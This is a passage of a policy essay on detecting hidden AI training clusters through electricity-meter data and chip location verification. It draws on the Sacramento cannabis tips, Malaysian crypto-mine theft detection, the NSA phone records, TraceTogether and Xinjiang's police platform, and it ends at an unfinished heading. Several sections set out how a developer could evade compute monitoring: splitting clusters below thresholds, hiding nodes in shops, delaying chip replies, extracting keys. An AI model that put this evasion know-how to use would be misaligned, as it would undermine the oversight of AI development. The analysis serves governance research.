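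Alfonso Nguyen, a college counsellor, lives with his elderly mother in Sacramento County and has never grown cannabis. In *Declaration of Alfonso Nguyen in Support of Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025), he explains that he heats or cools his home almost constantly because a spinal cord injury prevents his body from regulating its temperature, and that he also charges an electric wheelchair. In May 2020, two sheriff's deputies told him that SMUD, the local electric utility, had reported his electricity use, and demanded to search the house. When he refused, one deputy called him a liar and put a hand over his holstered gun. A few years earlier, deputies without a warrant had pushed past him and searched his home, but found nothing.

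Nobody has published the share of the 33,000 tips that were wrong. The city points out that nearly 97% of its investigations of illegal growing began with SMUD's data. This shows how much the police relied on the lists, but not how often the lists were right.

The city imposed nearly $100 million in fines on property owners in two years, and more than 85% of the total fell on owners of Asian descent, according to EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al*. EFF says an analyst avoided searching a mostly white neighbourhood and a police official removed non-Asian names from a list before passing it on. An analyst had described one suspicious home as "4k, Asian". SMUD denies any scheme to target Asian customers. It says that in one exchange its employee was confirming details of a tip, and that it had no part in choosing names for the police. The court ended the programme without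 relying on the discrimination claim, so these disputes remain unresolved.

### What the court stopped

EFF's clients argued that the programme broke a state privacy law and the California constitution. The city replied that police received names, addresses and monthly totals, but never hourly readings. It cited a 1999 state appeals court ruling that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the quantity of electricity they use. EFF considers this irrelevant because SMUD searched the hourly readings at the police's request and gave them the results.

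SMUD also noted that the clients' own expert had long held that readings more than half an hour apart don't invade privacy, although he took a different view in this case. It argued that the law required it to answer police requests, and that customers consented through its privacy policy. Anyone who objected could pay about $145, plus $14 a month, for an old-fashioned meter, though only around 700 customers have one.

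In November 2025 the judge ruled that regular requests for data on whole zip codes were not part of an "ongoing investigation", the exception SMUD relied on. At the hearing, she had called the programme "a dragnet for all the users within a particular zip code". But the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) orders only SMUD to stop, and only under the privacy statute. The court rejected the constitutional claim and all claims against the city. California's legislature could therefore permit a similar search for AI chips by changing one law.

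Police had been receiving the lists for about eight years when the clients sued in 2022, and the judgment came more than three years later. According to EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026), the clients' lawyers went through nearly 100,000 pages of documents, and SMUD had not kept much of its correspondence with the police. The lawyers asked for about $2.1 million in fees. Few people who receive a mistaken visit from the police could bring such a case themselves.

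### Malaysia's search for cryptocurrency mines

Cryptocurrency miners run computers around the clock to earn digital coins, so their electricity use resembles an AI cluster's more than a cannabis farm's does. Mining is legal in Malaysia, but many miners bypass the meter to avoid paying for power. In November 2025 the country's energy ministry reported that the national power company, Tenaga Nasional, had found miners doing this at 13,827 premises since 2020 and had lost 4.57 billion ringgit (about $1.1 billion) as a result.

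The stolen electricity averaged about 330,000 ringgit per site. At half a ringgit per kWh, roughly the commercial price, that would run sixteen H100s for nearly four years. So the company was looking for sites at least comparable in size to the smallest clusters in the draft treaty.

Tenaga Nasional measures how much power leaves its local substations and compares this with the total recorded on customers' meters. A large gap suggests that someone on that line is stealing electricity. The utility also keeps a database of owners and tenants of suspected premises. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that drones with thermal cameras flew over shops and empty houses while police used handheld sensors on the ground. Miners responded by moving often and fitting heat shields, and some played recordings of birdsong to cover the fan noise.

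The campaign found thousands of sites without ending the practice. Tenaga Nasional recorded 610 cases of electricity theft for mining in 2018 and 2,397 in 2024. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but the government was worried enough in late 2025 to set up a new committee that included the finance ministry and the central bank.

The most useful of these methods would fail against a careful AI developer, because it detects stolen electricity. A developer that has spent $800,000 on a node can afford $2,500 a month for power, and if it pays the bill, the substation and meter readings match. An inspector would then have to do what SMUD did and decide which paying customers used a suspicious amount.

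### Which clusters a meter could reveal

Rahman writes that a large cluster split into nodes below the monitoring threshold would be undetectable "by thermal and electrical means". The claim is reasonable for satellites and regional grid data, which can't pick out one house, but too strong for an electricity meter on the house itself.

| Building or equipment | Average power | Electricity per month |
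| --- | --- | --- |
| One high-end graphics card, running constantly | 0.6 kW | 420 kWh |
| Average American home | 1.2 kW | 875 kWh |
| Sacramento's threshold for a warning letter | 3.8 kW | 2,800 kWh |
| Sacramento's threshold for skipping the letter | 11 kW | 8,000 kWh |
| Sixteen H100s | 20 kW | 14,600 kWh |
| Average American commercial building | 23 kW | 17,000 kWh |

Sixteen H100s in a house would use more than five times as much electricity as the amount that interested Sacramento's police, so the monthly total alone would be enough to detect them. Rahman's simulated run the size of Llama 3.1-405B uses larger nodes, each with 50 older A100 chips and drawing about 40 kW.

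A node is much easier to hide in a commercial building. Federal survey data from 2018 imply that the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings draw 23 kW on average, so a node in the back room of a shop would only double the average building's electricity use. Greenhouses, restaurants with walk-in freezers and garages that charge several electric vans can all use this much. A company could also put the node in its own server room, where an inspector would expect to find computers. Rahman's statement is nearly true for buildings like these.

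Electricity use will also become a weaker signal as chips improve. Nvidia rates a server with eight B200s, the equivalent of about 18 H100s, at about 14.3 kW. The computing power of sixteen H100s now needs about 13 kW instead of 20. A developer could divide sixteen H100s among four houses, at around 5 kW each, although using more nodes makes the training less efficient.

Electricity use can't reveal AI training on a home computer, because a single graphics card draws about as much power as a small heater on a low setting. Running the card all month would use as much electricity as driving an electric car 1,400 miles.

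Hourly readings would help to distinguish a cluster from a car charger. The charger may draw 7 to 11 kW, but usually only for a few hours at night, while the cluster's load hardly changes for months. The short pauses in which nodes exchange updates would not show up in an hourly reading. To reduce false alarms, an inspector would therefore need the detailed data that reveals the most about other households. Even with that data, the inspector could hardly tell a legal cryptocurrency mine from an illegal training run.

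### How many innocent homes

Suppose developers have hidden 1,000 nodes among 130 million American homes. A program reads every meter, detects 90% of the nodes and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other homes. It then produces

0.9 × 1,000 = 900 correct flags

0.001 × 130,000,000 = 130,000 false ones

The program correctly clears 99.9% of innocent homes, but there are so many of them that only one flag in 145 is correct. If the country contained just one hidden run of 34 nodes, the number Rahman's developer needs to pass 10^25 FLOP, the program would flag about 31 of those nodes along with the same 130,000 innocent homes.

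The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, for which 0.1% is only an assumption.

| Share of innocent homes flagged | Innocent homes flagged | Innocent homes for each node found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 650,000 | 722 |
| 0.1% | 130,000 | 144 |
| 0.01% | 13,000 | 14 |
| 0.001% | 1,300 | 1.4 |

The top row matches the yearly rate at which SMUD sent tips to police, although some of those tips were correct. A search for AI nodes could probably achieve a lower rate, because very few houses use 20 kW continuously. If the rate fell to 0.001%, the list would be short enough for officials to check by telephone. The rate would rise again if they lowered the threshold to find more efficient chips, as Sacramento did when searching for growers.

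### What would happen after a flag

Police could feasibly search all 130,900 homes on the list. If each search took four officers four hours, the searches would take about 2.1 million officer-hours, a year's work for roughly 1,200 officers. The searches would burden the 130,000 innocent households more than the police, and some of those households would have an experience like Nguyen's.

American law shouldn't allow this. A judge may issue a search warrant only if there is probable cause, which the Supreme Court describes as a fair probability of finding evidence. A chance of one in 145 is far below that, so police would need further evidence about each house.

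The mildest first step is to send letters like Sacramento's. These might persuade a cannabis grower to stop, but a developer with two servers could load them into a van well before the 30 days were up. Officials might instead compare the flagged addresses with chip purchases or internet traffic. If this second check kept 90% of the real nodes and cleared 99% of the innocent homes, the list would shrink to 810 nodes and 1,300 innocent homes. Each remaining address would have a 38% chance of being a node, which a judge might well consider enough for a warrant. But officials would first have to examine the purchases or internet use of all 130,900 households. The check would also work less well on people with unusual hobbies, such as legal cryptocurrency mining, which uses many chips as well as a lot of electricity.

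If both checks worked this well, they would catch 81% of nodes in houses, far more than the 1% per node assumed earlier for the draft treaty. A run with only two nodes, both in houses, would escape notice less than 4% of the time. A sensible developer would therefore rent a shop or an office, and householders would go on receiving letters and visits while the nodes were somewhere else.

Officials who repeated the search every three months would flag many of the same homes each time unless they kept a list of those they had cleared. To be useful, the list would have to record why each home used so much electricity, such as a kiln, a large aquarium or a medical condition. Nguyen would have to tell the government about his spinal injury to avoid a visit from the police. A government with different suspicions could also use these records. In Xinjiang, Chinese police have treated unusual electricity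 use as a reason to investigate people.

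## Three surveillance systems and what became of them

One objection to monitoring AI training is that some government will eventually use the system for something else. Governments have built many surveillance systems in the name of safety, and a few are documented well enough to check what happened next. The United States collected records of most Americans' phone calls for 14 years and then stopped. Singapore ran a Covid contact-tracing system for nearly four years, let police use the data during that time, and then closed it. In Xinjiang, a region of north-western China, police used a data platform to pick out people for detention camps.

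None of these systems involved AI chips, but a register of chip owners would raise the same questions about what can be learned from the data, whether the system works, who else uses it, and who can make the government stop.

### Where the word "turnkey" comes from

William Binney was a mathematician who had helped automate the eavesdropping of the National Security Agency (NSA). EFF recounts that in a 2012 interview with the journalist James Bamford for *Wired*, he held his thumb and forefinger close together and said, "We are, like, that far from a turnkey totalitarian state." A turnkey product is one that the buyer can use at once.

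Binney's evidence was where the NSA had put its equipment. He said it had tapped switching buildings around the country, which carried domestic calls and emails as well as international traffic. Tapping cables where they come ashore would have limited it to international traffic, which was all the law then allowed. The NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, appeared to deny the main points to Congress that month, including that the agency was taking Americans' phone records, though it had been collecting them for about ten years.

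Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor who revealed that collection in June 2013, made a related argument in an interview replayed on American public radio (Talk of the Nation, *Opinion Roundup*, 2013). He said that only policy restrained the surveillance, and policy can change. He said a new leader would cite some crisis and "flip the switch", and by then the public could do nothing to oppose it. He called the result "turn-key tyranny", and Popik's *Turnkey Tyranny* reproduces the passage.

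Bostrom later listed the same risk as a drawback of keeping surveillance on standby. Snowden's version is the easiest to check because he makes two definite claims, that the rules will loosen and that the public won't be able to tighten them again.

### A record of most Americans' calls

The fullest account of the phone-records programme is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism measures. Its members had access to classified documents.

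The programme began soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, on the president's authority alone. From May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved it about every 90 days. The court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's lawyers. Some phone companies sent the NSA nearly all their call records every day. The records showed the numbers, date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said, and the NSA could keep them for five years.

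An analyst who wanted to search the database started from one phone number, called the seed. One of 22 officials first had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number had a connection to terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and so on for three steps. If each phone is in contact with k others and none of the contacts overlap, a single search reaches

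k + k² + k³

numbers. For k = 100, that is just over a million. Real contacts overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but one approved suspicion still exposed a very large number of people who had never spoken to the suspect.

Even without recordings, call records can reveal a lot about a person's private life, such as a call to a suicide hotline or a divorce lawyer. PCLOB also worried that journalists' sources, whistleblowers and members of campaign groups might stop making certain calls if they knew the government kept a list of them.

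### What fourteen years of records achieved

PCLOB could not identify any threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Otherwise, the records mostly gave investigators more leads on people they already knew about, or reassured them that a foreign plot had no American connection.

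That reassurance has some value when investigators are short of time. Two of the five board members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, wrote separate statements opposing the majority's call to end the programme. Preventing a rare disaster is also hard to demonstrate, and seven years without a success don't prove that the eighth would have failed too. But the board's findings rest on the NSA's best cases, which the agency had every reason to present, in secret if necessary.

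### Rules that the software didn't follow

Before the court began overseeing the program in 2006, the NSA had built software that compared each day's new phone records with an "alert list" of numbers its analysts were interested in. The court's order allowed searches only for numbers that had passed the suspicion test, but the NSA kept running the software unchanged. By January 2009 the list held nearly 18,000 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 had passed the test, so about eight in nine of the automatic searches broke the order. The violations had continued daily for more than two and a half years, while officials told the court under oath that they were complying.

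The NSA said it had thought the restrictions applied only to "archived" records, and that the incoming ones weren't archived yet. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this "strains credulity". Alexander also explained that no single person had a complete technical understanding of how the system worked, which is more worrying for anyone designing one.

Further violations followed. Over five days in 2008, 31 analysts searched the database without realizing they were doing so. Two others later searched for 280 foreign numbers without checking whether the numbers met the standard, despite new software and training meant to prevent this. The NSA also gave other intelligence agencies access to search results, including information about Americans. In March 2009 Walton ordered the NSA to get the court's permission for every search, but he let the collection continue because the government insisted that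 it was vital. Six months later, the NSA regained the power to approve its own searches.

PCLOB found no significant deliberate misuse of the phone records and attributed the violations to the programme's scale and complexity. But elsewhere in the agency, employees had knowingly abused eavesdropping systems. In September 2013 the NSA's inspector general told the Senate of 12 substantiated cases since 2003, several of which involved spying on spouses or lovers. That is a small number for an organisation of tens of thousands of people, but it includes only the cases the agency discovered.

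The written rules became stricter between 2001 and 2009, the opposite of Snowden's prediction, but the changes had little effect on the software until someone at the Justice Department asked how it worked.

### How the programme ended

The oversight board might have noticed earlier, but it had no members from January 2008 to August 2012, and its chairman took office a week before Snowden's disclosures. *USA Today* had reported in May 2006 that the NSA was building a database of Americans' calls, but the programme went on for another nine years. Snowden's documents made the programme much harder to deny, and the government then began to confirm the details.

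PCLOB concluded in January 2014 that Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the law the government relied on, did not authorise the programme. A federal appeals court agreed in May 2015. The law was also about to expire, so the programme's supporters needed a majority in Congress to renew it, while opponents only had to block renewal. In June 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which banned bulk collection, and the NSA stopped that November.

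Under the new law, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request those within two steps of a number the court had approved. This narrower program still produced a lot of data. FCW, a government technology news site, reports that the NSA received more than 434 million records from 11 targets in 2018, or about 39 million per target, though some were duplicates.

The replacement also worked badly. The companies kept sending records that the NSA had no right to receive, and in 2018 the agency deleted three years' worth of records. In its 2020 review, PCLOB found that the errors had recurred despite considerable effort to fix them, and that the programme had cost over $100 million in three years. The *New York Times* reported that the programme had produced only two leads the FBI didn't already have.

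*Statement of Chairman Adam Klein* confirms that the NSA suspended the programme and decommissioned the equipment that collected the records. The Trump administration still asked Congress to make the legal authority permanent. Leaders of both parties wanted to end it, and Congress let it lapse in March 2020.

This counts strongly against the claim that nobody can dismantle such a system. A government that had told a court the records were vital gave them up, and later scrapped the system for collecting them. This was fairly easy because the records were of little use and people were moving from phone calls to apps that leave no call records. A system that regularly caught terrorists or helped politicians win elections would have had more determined defenders.

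### What remained

Much of the NSA's other collection continued. The agency still gathers the messages of foreigners abroad, including those they exchange with Americans, under a separate law, Section 702. It has also acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet use from data brokers. *PCLOB Declines to Release Report on Surveillance-Related Order* (Herchenroeder, 2020) reports that Senator Richard Burr, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the president could carry out surveillance under Executive Order 12333 without Congress, including the kind legislators were arguing about. The order, issued in 1981, has no expiry date.

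In an earlier case, Congress stopped funding Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon plan to search many databases for signs of terrorism, in 2003. Bamford told Democracy Now! in 2012 that the NSA had since partly carried out the idea in secret. If he is right, Congress ended only the work it could see.

### A promise about contact tracing

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020. It ran as a phone app or on a small token, and used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby for some time. When someone caught Covid, officials could find the people that person might have infected.

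TraceTogether collected very little by the standards of surveillance systems. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible, explains in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021) that it recorded no locations and kept encrypted contact data on the user's device, which erased the data after 25 days. The government published the code. Balakrishnan said that 78% of residents took part.

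TraceTogether also seems to have been useful. OpenGov Asia reports that it and other digital tools cut the average contact-tracing time from four days to less than one and a half. The figure doesn't separate TraceTogether's effect from that of the other tools, which included SafeEntry, a system for checking in at shops and workplaces. Still, a reduction of more than two and a half days matters for a disease that people often pass on within a week.

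The original privacy policy said the data would "only be used solely for the purpose of contact tracing", according to MIT Technology Review's *Singapore’s police now have access to contact tracing data* (2021). An opposition speech published by the Workers' Party (2021) says several ministers gave the same assurance from at least mid-2020. But the police had never agreed to any exemption, and no law provided one.

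### How the police came to have the data

On 4 January 2021 a member of Singapore's parliament asked whether police could use TraceTogether data in criminal investigations. Tan (2021) answered in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* that the Criminal Procedure Code let police obtain any data, including TraceTogether data. The government changed the privacy policy the same day. The power also covered SafeEntry and BluePass, a contact-tracing device for migrant workers, according to CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*.

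Balakrishnan told parliament the next day that he had not thought of the Code when he made his promise. The Star's *Singapore used contact tracing data in case involving murder* (2021) reports that police had already used the data once. An opposition speaker later asked why nobody else in the government had pointed out the mistake in all those months.

The police already had a general power to demand data, and it applied to TraceTogether from the start, so no one had to extend it. In most countries, the police and the tax office could likewise demand data from a chip registry or a cloud company's customer file unless the law that created it barred them.

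The design limited the damage. Police had to order a particular person to hand over a phone or token, which held at most 25 days of contacts. They couldn't search everyone's movements remotely, although the government did hold the data infected people had submitted.

Other democracies had similar incidents. In Western Australia, police used records from a Covid check-in app while investigating the murder of a motorcycle-gang leader, and in 2021 the state passed a law to stop the practice. In late 2021, police in Mainz, Germany, obtained check-in data from the Luca app to find witnesses to a fatal fall, although German law already forbade this. A clear prohibition would have settled the question in Singapore, but the Mainz case shows that officials can ignore one when the data is available and the cause seems good.

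### The new law and the shutdown

Singapore's government admitted its error within four days and promised to limit police use of contact-tracing data by law to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape (MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry, *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*, 2021). Parliament debated and passed the bill on 2 February 2021 under an urgent procedure (Malay Mail, 2021).

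The law restricted police access but also made it official. Fan (2021), in *'Trust was broken', PSP opposes TraceTogether Bill*, reports that the opposition Progress Singapore Party voted against the law and wanted the government to keep its original promise. The government replied that no minister could reasonably deny the police evidence of a murder. The argument many people would accept for murder also works for the next crime on the list, and the governing party, which held 83 of the 93 elected seats, could have added one at any time.

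It didn't, and the system closed. The public could uninstall the app from February 2023, by which time the health ministry had deleted the data that identified people, according to Mothership (2023). The government kept registration details for another year so that it could restart the system quickly if a dangerous new variant appeared. MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) announced that the government had deleted these too and dismantled the servers. The government is keeping only the data from the murder case, indefinitely, in case the person convicted appeals.

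The shutdown was based on section 82(8) of the Covid law, under which a minister sets the date when the system is no longer necessary. After that date, officials must stop collecting data and delete what they have. Unlike the American law, this clause had no fixed expiry date, so the government could keep the system for as long as it liked. No outsiders checked that the data had been deleted. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) argued for an audit because deleting data from a large system with backups is complicated and the records also covered about 10 million visitors.

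Singapore's case gives some support to the idea of collecting data for one emergency and then stopping. But everyone could see that the emergency had ended. A danger from AI training would probably have no such end, because people would still know how to train a model.

### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

The Chinese authorities also described their system in Xinjiang as a safety measure. In 2014, attackers linked to the region killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming and 39 at a market in Ürümqi, and the government began a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism. Most of the region's Uyghurs and Kazakhs are Muslim, and during the campaign the authorities treated much of their ordinary religious life as a warning sign.

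The police combined their information in the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which they began building in 2016. Human Rights Watch obtained the mobile app that officers used to enter data and receive instructions, and had the Berlin security company Cure53 reverse engineer it. Human Rights Watch published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019).

The app asked officers to record details such as a person's blood type, height, car colour and religious practice. The wider platform also collected data from checkpoints, cameras and devices that identify nearby phones. It then flagged particular people for officers to investigate. Human Rights Watch found that the app singled out 36 types of person for special attention, including people who seldom spoke to their neighbours, avoided using the front door or collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". The app also listed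 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many of the VPNs that people use to get around censorship.

A separate screen covered unusual electricity use. It gave the officer the person's name, address and consumption, and the officer had to find out why consumption had risen. A new appliance or building work was an acceptable answer. It was suspicious to have welding equipment with no obvious reason to own it, or to have no explanation at all. Sacramento's police had asked householders a similar question when looking for cannabis, but an American with no good answer could close the door and later go to court.

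Human Rights Watch could see what information the app collected, but not how the central system weighted it. Many of the rules the group found were simple, such as an alert when someone was using a phone registered to another person. Officials did much of the work by going from house to house and typing in what they saw.

### From a flag to a camp

The clearest evidence linking the platform to detention is a leaked police bulletin, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019 as part of the China Cables. According to the bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. About two-thirds of those flagged were therefore detained, nearly all without a trial.

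In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had flagged. The great majority appeared to have been detained for lawful behaviour, such as studying the Quran without permission, travelling, or repeatedly switching off a phone. Researchers have estimated that the camps held around a million people at their height, though nobody outside the government knows how many of them the platform selected.

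The government has claimed success, reporting in a March 2019 policy paper that Xinjiang had gone more than two years without a terrorist attack. That may be true, but it had also detained a large part of the adult male population in some districts and sent large numbers of police into the region, so the claim is little evidence of what the software contributed. Even if the platform had identified every would-be attacker, it would also have led the government to imprison a very large number of people who weren't planning attacks.

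The platform's aim was political from the start, so it is hard to say that the platform itself was repurposed, but the data fed into it was. Meters exist for billing, and petrol stations and parcel services have their own reasons to know their customers. Each kind of record was fairly harmless until the police combined it with the others.

Human Rights Watch concluded that many of the surveillance practices in Xinjiang, perhaps all, appeared to break Chinese law, but no independent court or newspaper in China could act to stop them. The United States restricted exports to Xinjiang's police and several surveillance companies in October 2019. That December, the regional government said that everyone in the camps had "graduated", although many former detainees had received long prison sentences. The government has never announced that it closed the platform.

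### Does the technology keep regimes in power?

We can't tell from Xinjiang how much the technology itself helps a government, because so much else happened there at the same time. In *AI-tocracy* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tried to measure this across China.

They collected 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news coverage, and almost 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. They used the contracts to identify facial-recognition systems that local police had bought. In the quarter after an episode of unrest, the local authorities bought more of these systems and more high-resolution cameras.

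To find out whether the purchases worked, they couldn't simply compare places with many cameras and places with few, since police buy cameras where they expect trouble. They used the weather instead. People protest more on fine days, and the police can't control the weather. In simplified form, the test is

unrest = b × weather + c × (weather × earlier AI purchases) + other factors

where b measures how much good weather increases unrest, and c how much that changes where police had already bought facial recognition. They found that b was positive and c negative: the same fine weather led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology.

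This is better evidence than most writing on digital repression offers, but it has two weaknesses. A place that buys facial recognition may also hire more police or improve its censorship, and either could reduce protests. The unrest figures come from news reports, so a government that got better at keeping protests out of the news would appear to have fewer protests.

The companies that won a facial-recognition contract also gained, producing about 49% more software products over the next two years, for commercial customers as well as the government. Beraja and his colleagues conclude that autocracy and this kind of AI can reinforce each other, because the regime gets a tool of control and its spending improves the industry that makes it.

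### Whether capacity or politics decides

One way to read these histories is that the capacity for surveillance makes abuse more likely, because using existing data for a new purpose takes little effort. Singapore's police didn't have to persuade anyone to build a tracking system, and the NSA's alert list kept running in violation of the rules because switching it off would have required someone's attention.

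The United States government had also changed the rules in an earlier crisis. It promised to keep answers to the 1940 census confidential. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Congress lifted that protection in the Second War Powers Act of 1942, and the Census Bureau gave data on where Japanese Americans lived, down to the city block, to the officials removing them from the West Coast. The historians William Seltzer and Margo Anderson later found that the bureau had also given the Treasury the names and addresses of 79 people in the Washington area. This is very close to what Snowden described, except that the president had not changed since before the war.

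The rival reading is that politics decides and the tools follow.

| System | Period of use | Use beyond the original promise | Who could force a change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US phone records | 2001–2015 in bulk, then by request until about 2019 | Thousands of unapproved numbers searched daily | Congress, courts, the press |
| TraceTogether | 2020–2024 | One murder investigation known by January 2021 | The governing party, under public pressure |
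| Xinjiang's platform | From about 2016, with no announced end | The stated purpose already covered ordinary religious life | The Communist Party's leaders |

The NSA held far more data on far more people than Singapore did, and its technical capacity was probably greater than that of the Xinjiang police. If capacity mattered most, the United States should have had the worst outcome of the three. Instead, the worst outcome was in Xinjiang, where the government wanted to control an entire population and could arrest anyone who opposed it. Beraja and his colleagues' results partly fit this reading, since the unrest came before the purchases.

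In a second paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of unrest. The imports coincided with a decline in the quality of the importing countries' political institutions. This is only a correlation, and a government already becoming more repressive would presumably buy such tools anyway.

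The two readings differ most over what a country gains by never building the system. If politics decides the outcome, a repressive government will build whatever it lacks, so refusing to build only delays it. Xinjiang suggests that this delay offers little protection. Chen Quanguo, the party secretary who oversaw the mass detentions, took office in August 2016, and ten months later the platform was flagging more than 24,000 people a week. But Chen already had compulsory identity cards, phones registered under real names, police checkpoints and electricity meters, and he advertised around 100,000 security jobs in his first year.

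Politics therefore seems to explain why these systems turned out so differently, while capacity explains how quickly and cheaply officials could act once they decided to. Both matter to anyone considering a register of AI chips. In a country with working courts, the register would probably lead to mistakes and some police requests. A government that wanted to persecute people would get little from a list of companies with servers but a great deal from cameras in homes.

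### What three cases cannot prove

These systems are a poor sample because they are famous. People know about the NSA's programme because Snowden leaked it, and about Xinjiang's platform because someone passed the app and the police documents to outsiders. The sample leaves out systems that nobody has exposed, some of which may be worse. It also leaves out thousands of registers of guns, aircraft or dangerous chemicals that have worked for decades without scandal.

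The countries also differed in several ways at once. China had the harshest government, the most intrusive data and the broadest purpose, so nobody can tell from these cases how the Xinjiang platform would have fared in a democracy, or what the Chinese police would have done with only phone records.

Nor do the two closures show that the chance of a turn to total control is small. The American bulk programme and TraceTogether ran for about 18 years between them, and neither became an instrument of dictatorship. If t is the yearly chance of that happening, the largest value that would still leave a 5% chance of 18 uneventful years satisfies

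(1 − t)^18 = 0.05

which gives t of about 15%. A system with a 15% yearly risk would almost certainly go wrong within fifty years, while one with a 0.1% risk would have about a 5% chance of doing so. Eighteen quiet years fit either.

Most importantly, none of the three systems passed from the government that built it to a much worse one, as Binney and Snowden feared. This happened in the Netherlands in 1940. Dutch municipal registers recorded each resident's religion for ordinary administration, and after the invasion the German occupiers used them to help find Jews. About three-quarters of the country's 140,000 Jews died, compared with about a quarter in France. Historians also point to the type of occupation, the lack of places to hide and the cooperation of Dutch officials, so the registers can't account for the whole difference. Resistance fighters thought the registers were important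 enough to blow up the Amsterdam registry in March 1943, but they destroyed only part of the records.

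## Chips that report their location, and monitoring that reveals less

The Dutch registers were dangerous because they recorded facts about people. Some researchers would rather monitor AI chips, with each check designed to tell officials little beyond its result. A chip could prove roughly where it is, for example, or stop working when its licence runs out. Such designs would leave most of the public alone, but whoever issued the licences could switch off other people's computers.

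### Timing a signal

After a chip is delivered, officials usually have to trust the buyer about where it goes next. They can hide a tracking device in a shipment, but it helps only until someone finds it. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities hid trackers in some shipments they thought likely to end up in China.

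*Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Asher Brass and Onni Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, looks for a way to build location checks into the chip. GPS is unsuitable because its signals rarely reach the inside of a data centre and anyone with about $200 of equipment can fake them. Brass and Aarne prefer to measure how long the chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. The signature shows that the right chip answered, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from the landmark.

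Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the message spent at most 5 of them travelling each way, so the chip is no more than

300 × 5 = 1,500 km

from the landmark. Light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km per millisecond, which lowers the limit to 1,000 km if the owner has no faster link, such as radio. The true distance is usually shorter still, since internet traffic takes detours and equipment adds delays. With several well-placed landmarks, recent methods have a median error below 10 km.

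An owner can delay a chip's reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer, so the method can prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far from one. To show that it is in Singapore and not in Kuala Lumpur, 300 km away, a chip would have to reply to a landmark in Singapore within 2 milliseconds. Honest owners would often fail such a strict test. After some trials with real connections, IAPS thought that failures might exceed 50% when the limit assumes the speed of light in a vacuum.

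The landmarks would be cheap. IAPS first estimated that they would cost less than $1 million over several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a much higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The top figure is about the price of 400 H100s. A demonstration on H100s used Google's existing cloud servers, and doing the same might reduce the cost.

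Someone with physical access to a chip might still extract its secret key and let another machine respond in its place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences instead. They re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

### What a location check would miss

Location checks are good at catching smuggled chips but do much less against small domestic training runs. A developer who keeps sixteen legally bought chips in a registered office passes every location check, whatever the chips are training. With an error of 10 km, an official couldn't tell whether the chips were in the office or in a garage across town.

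Location checks would help most by making a chip registry harder to cheat. A developer who claimed to keep 544 chips in one data centre could no longer spread them over 34 cities undetected. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that location means little without knowing who uses the chip, since the user of a server in Singapore might be an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. That is a fair objection to relying on location alone, and cloud companies would still have to check their customers.

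A company with a server room would lose little privacy. The chip would reveal which city it is in, which the company has probably already told the seller. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for such checks, says they protect privacy without enabling government surveillance. I think that is about right for data centres but would be wrong for laptops, because a record of a laptop's locations also shows where its owner has been.

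These proposals exclude most consumer hardware. Export controls target chips like the H100, not the standard graphics cards in gaming computers, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, although they cover a few of the fastest gaming cards. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, would consider limited controls on consumer cards only if governments later restricted their export. This spares millions of people from monitoring, but it also misses volunteer training networks. So far that gap matters little, because home graphics cards have contributed little computing power.

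### The Chip Security Act and the suspicion of back doors

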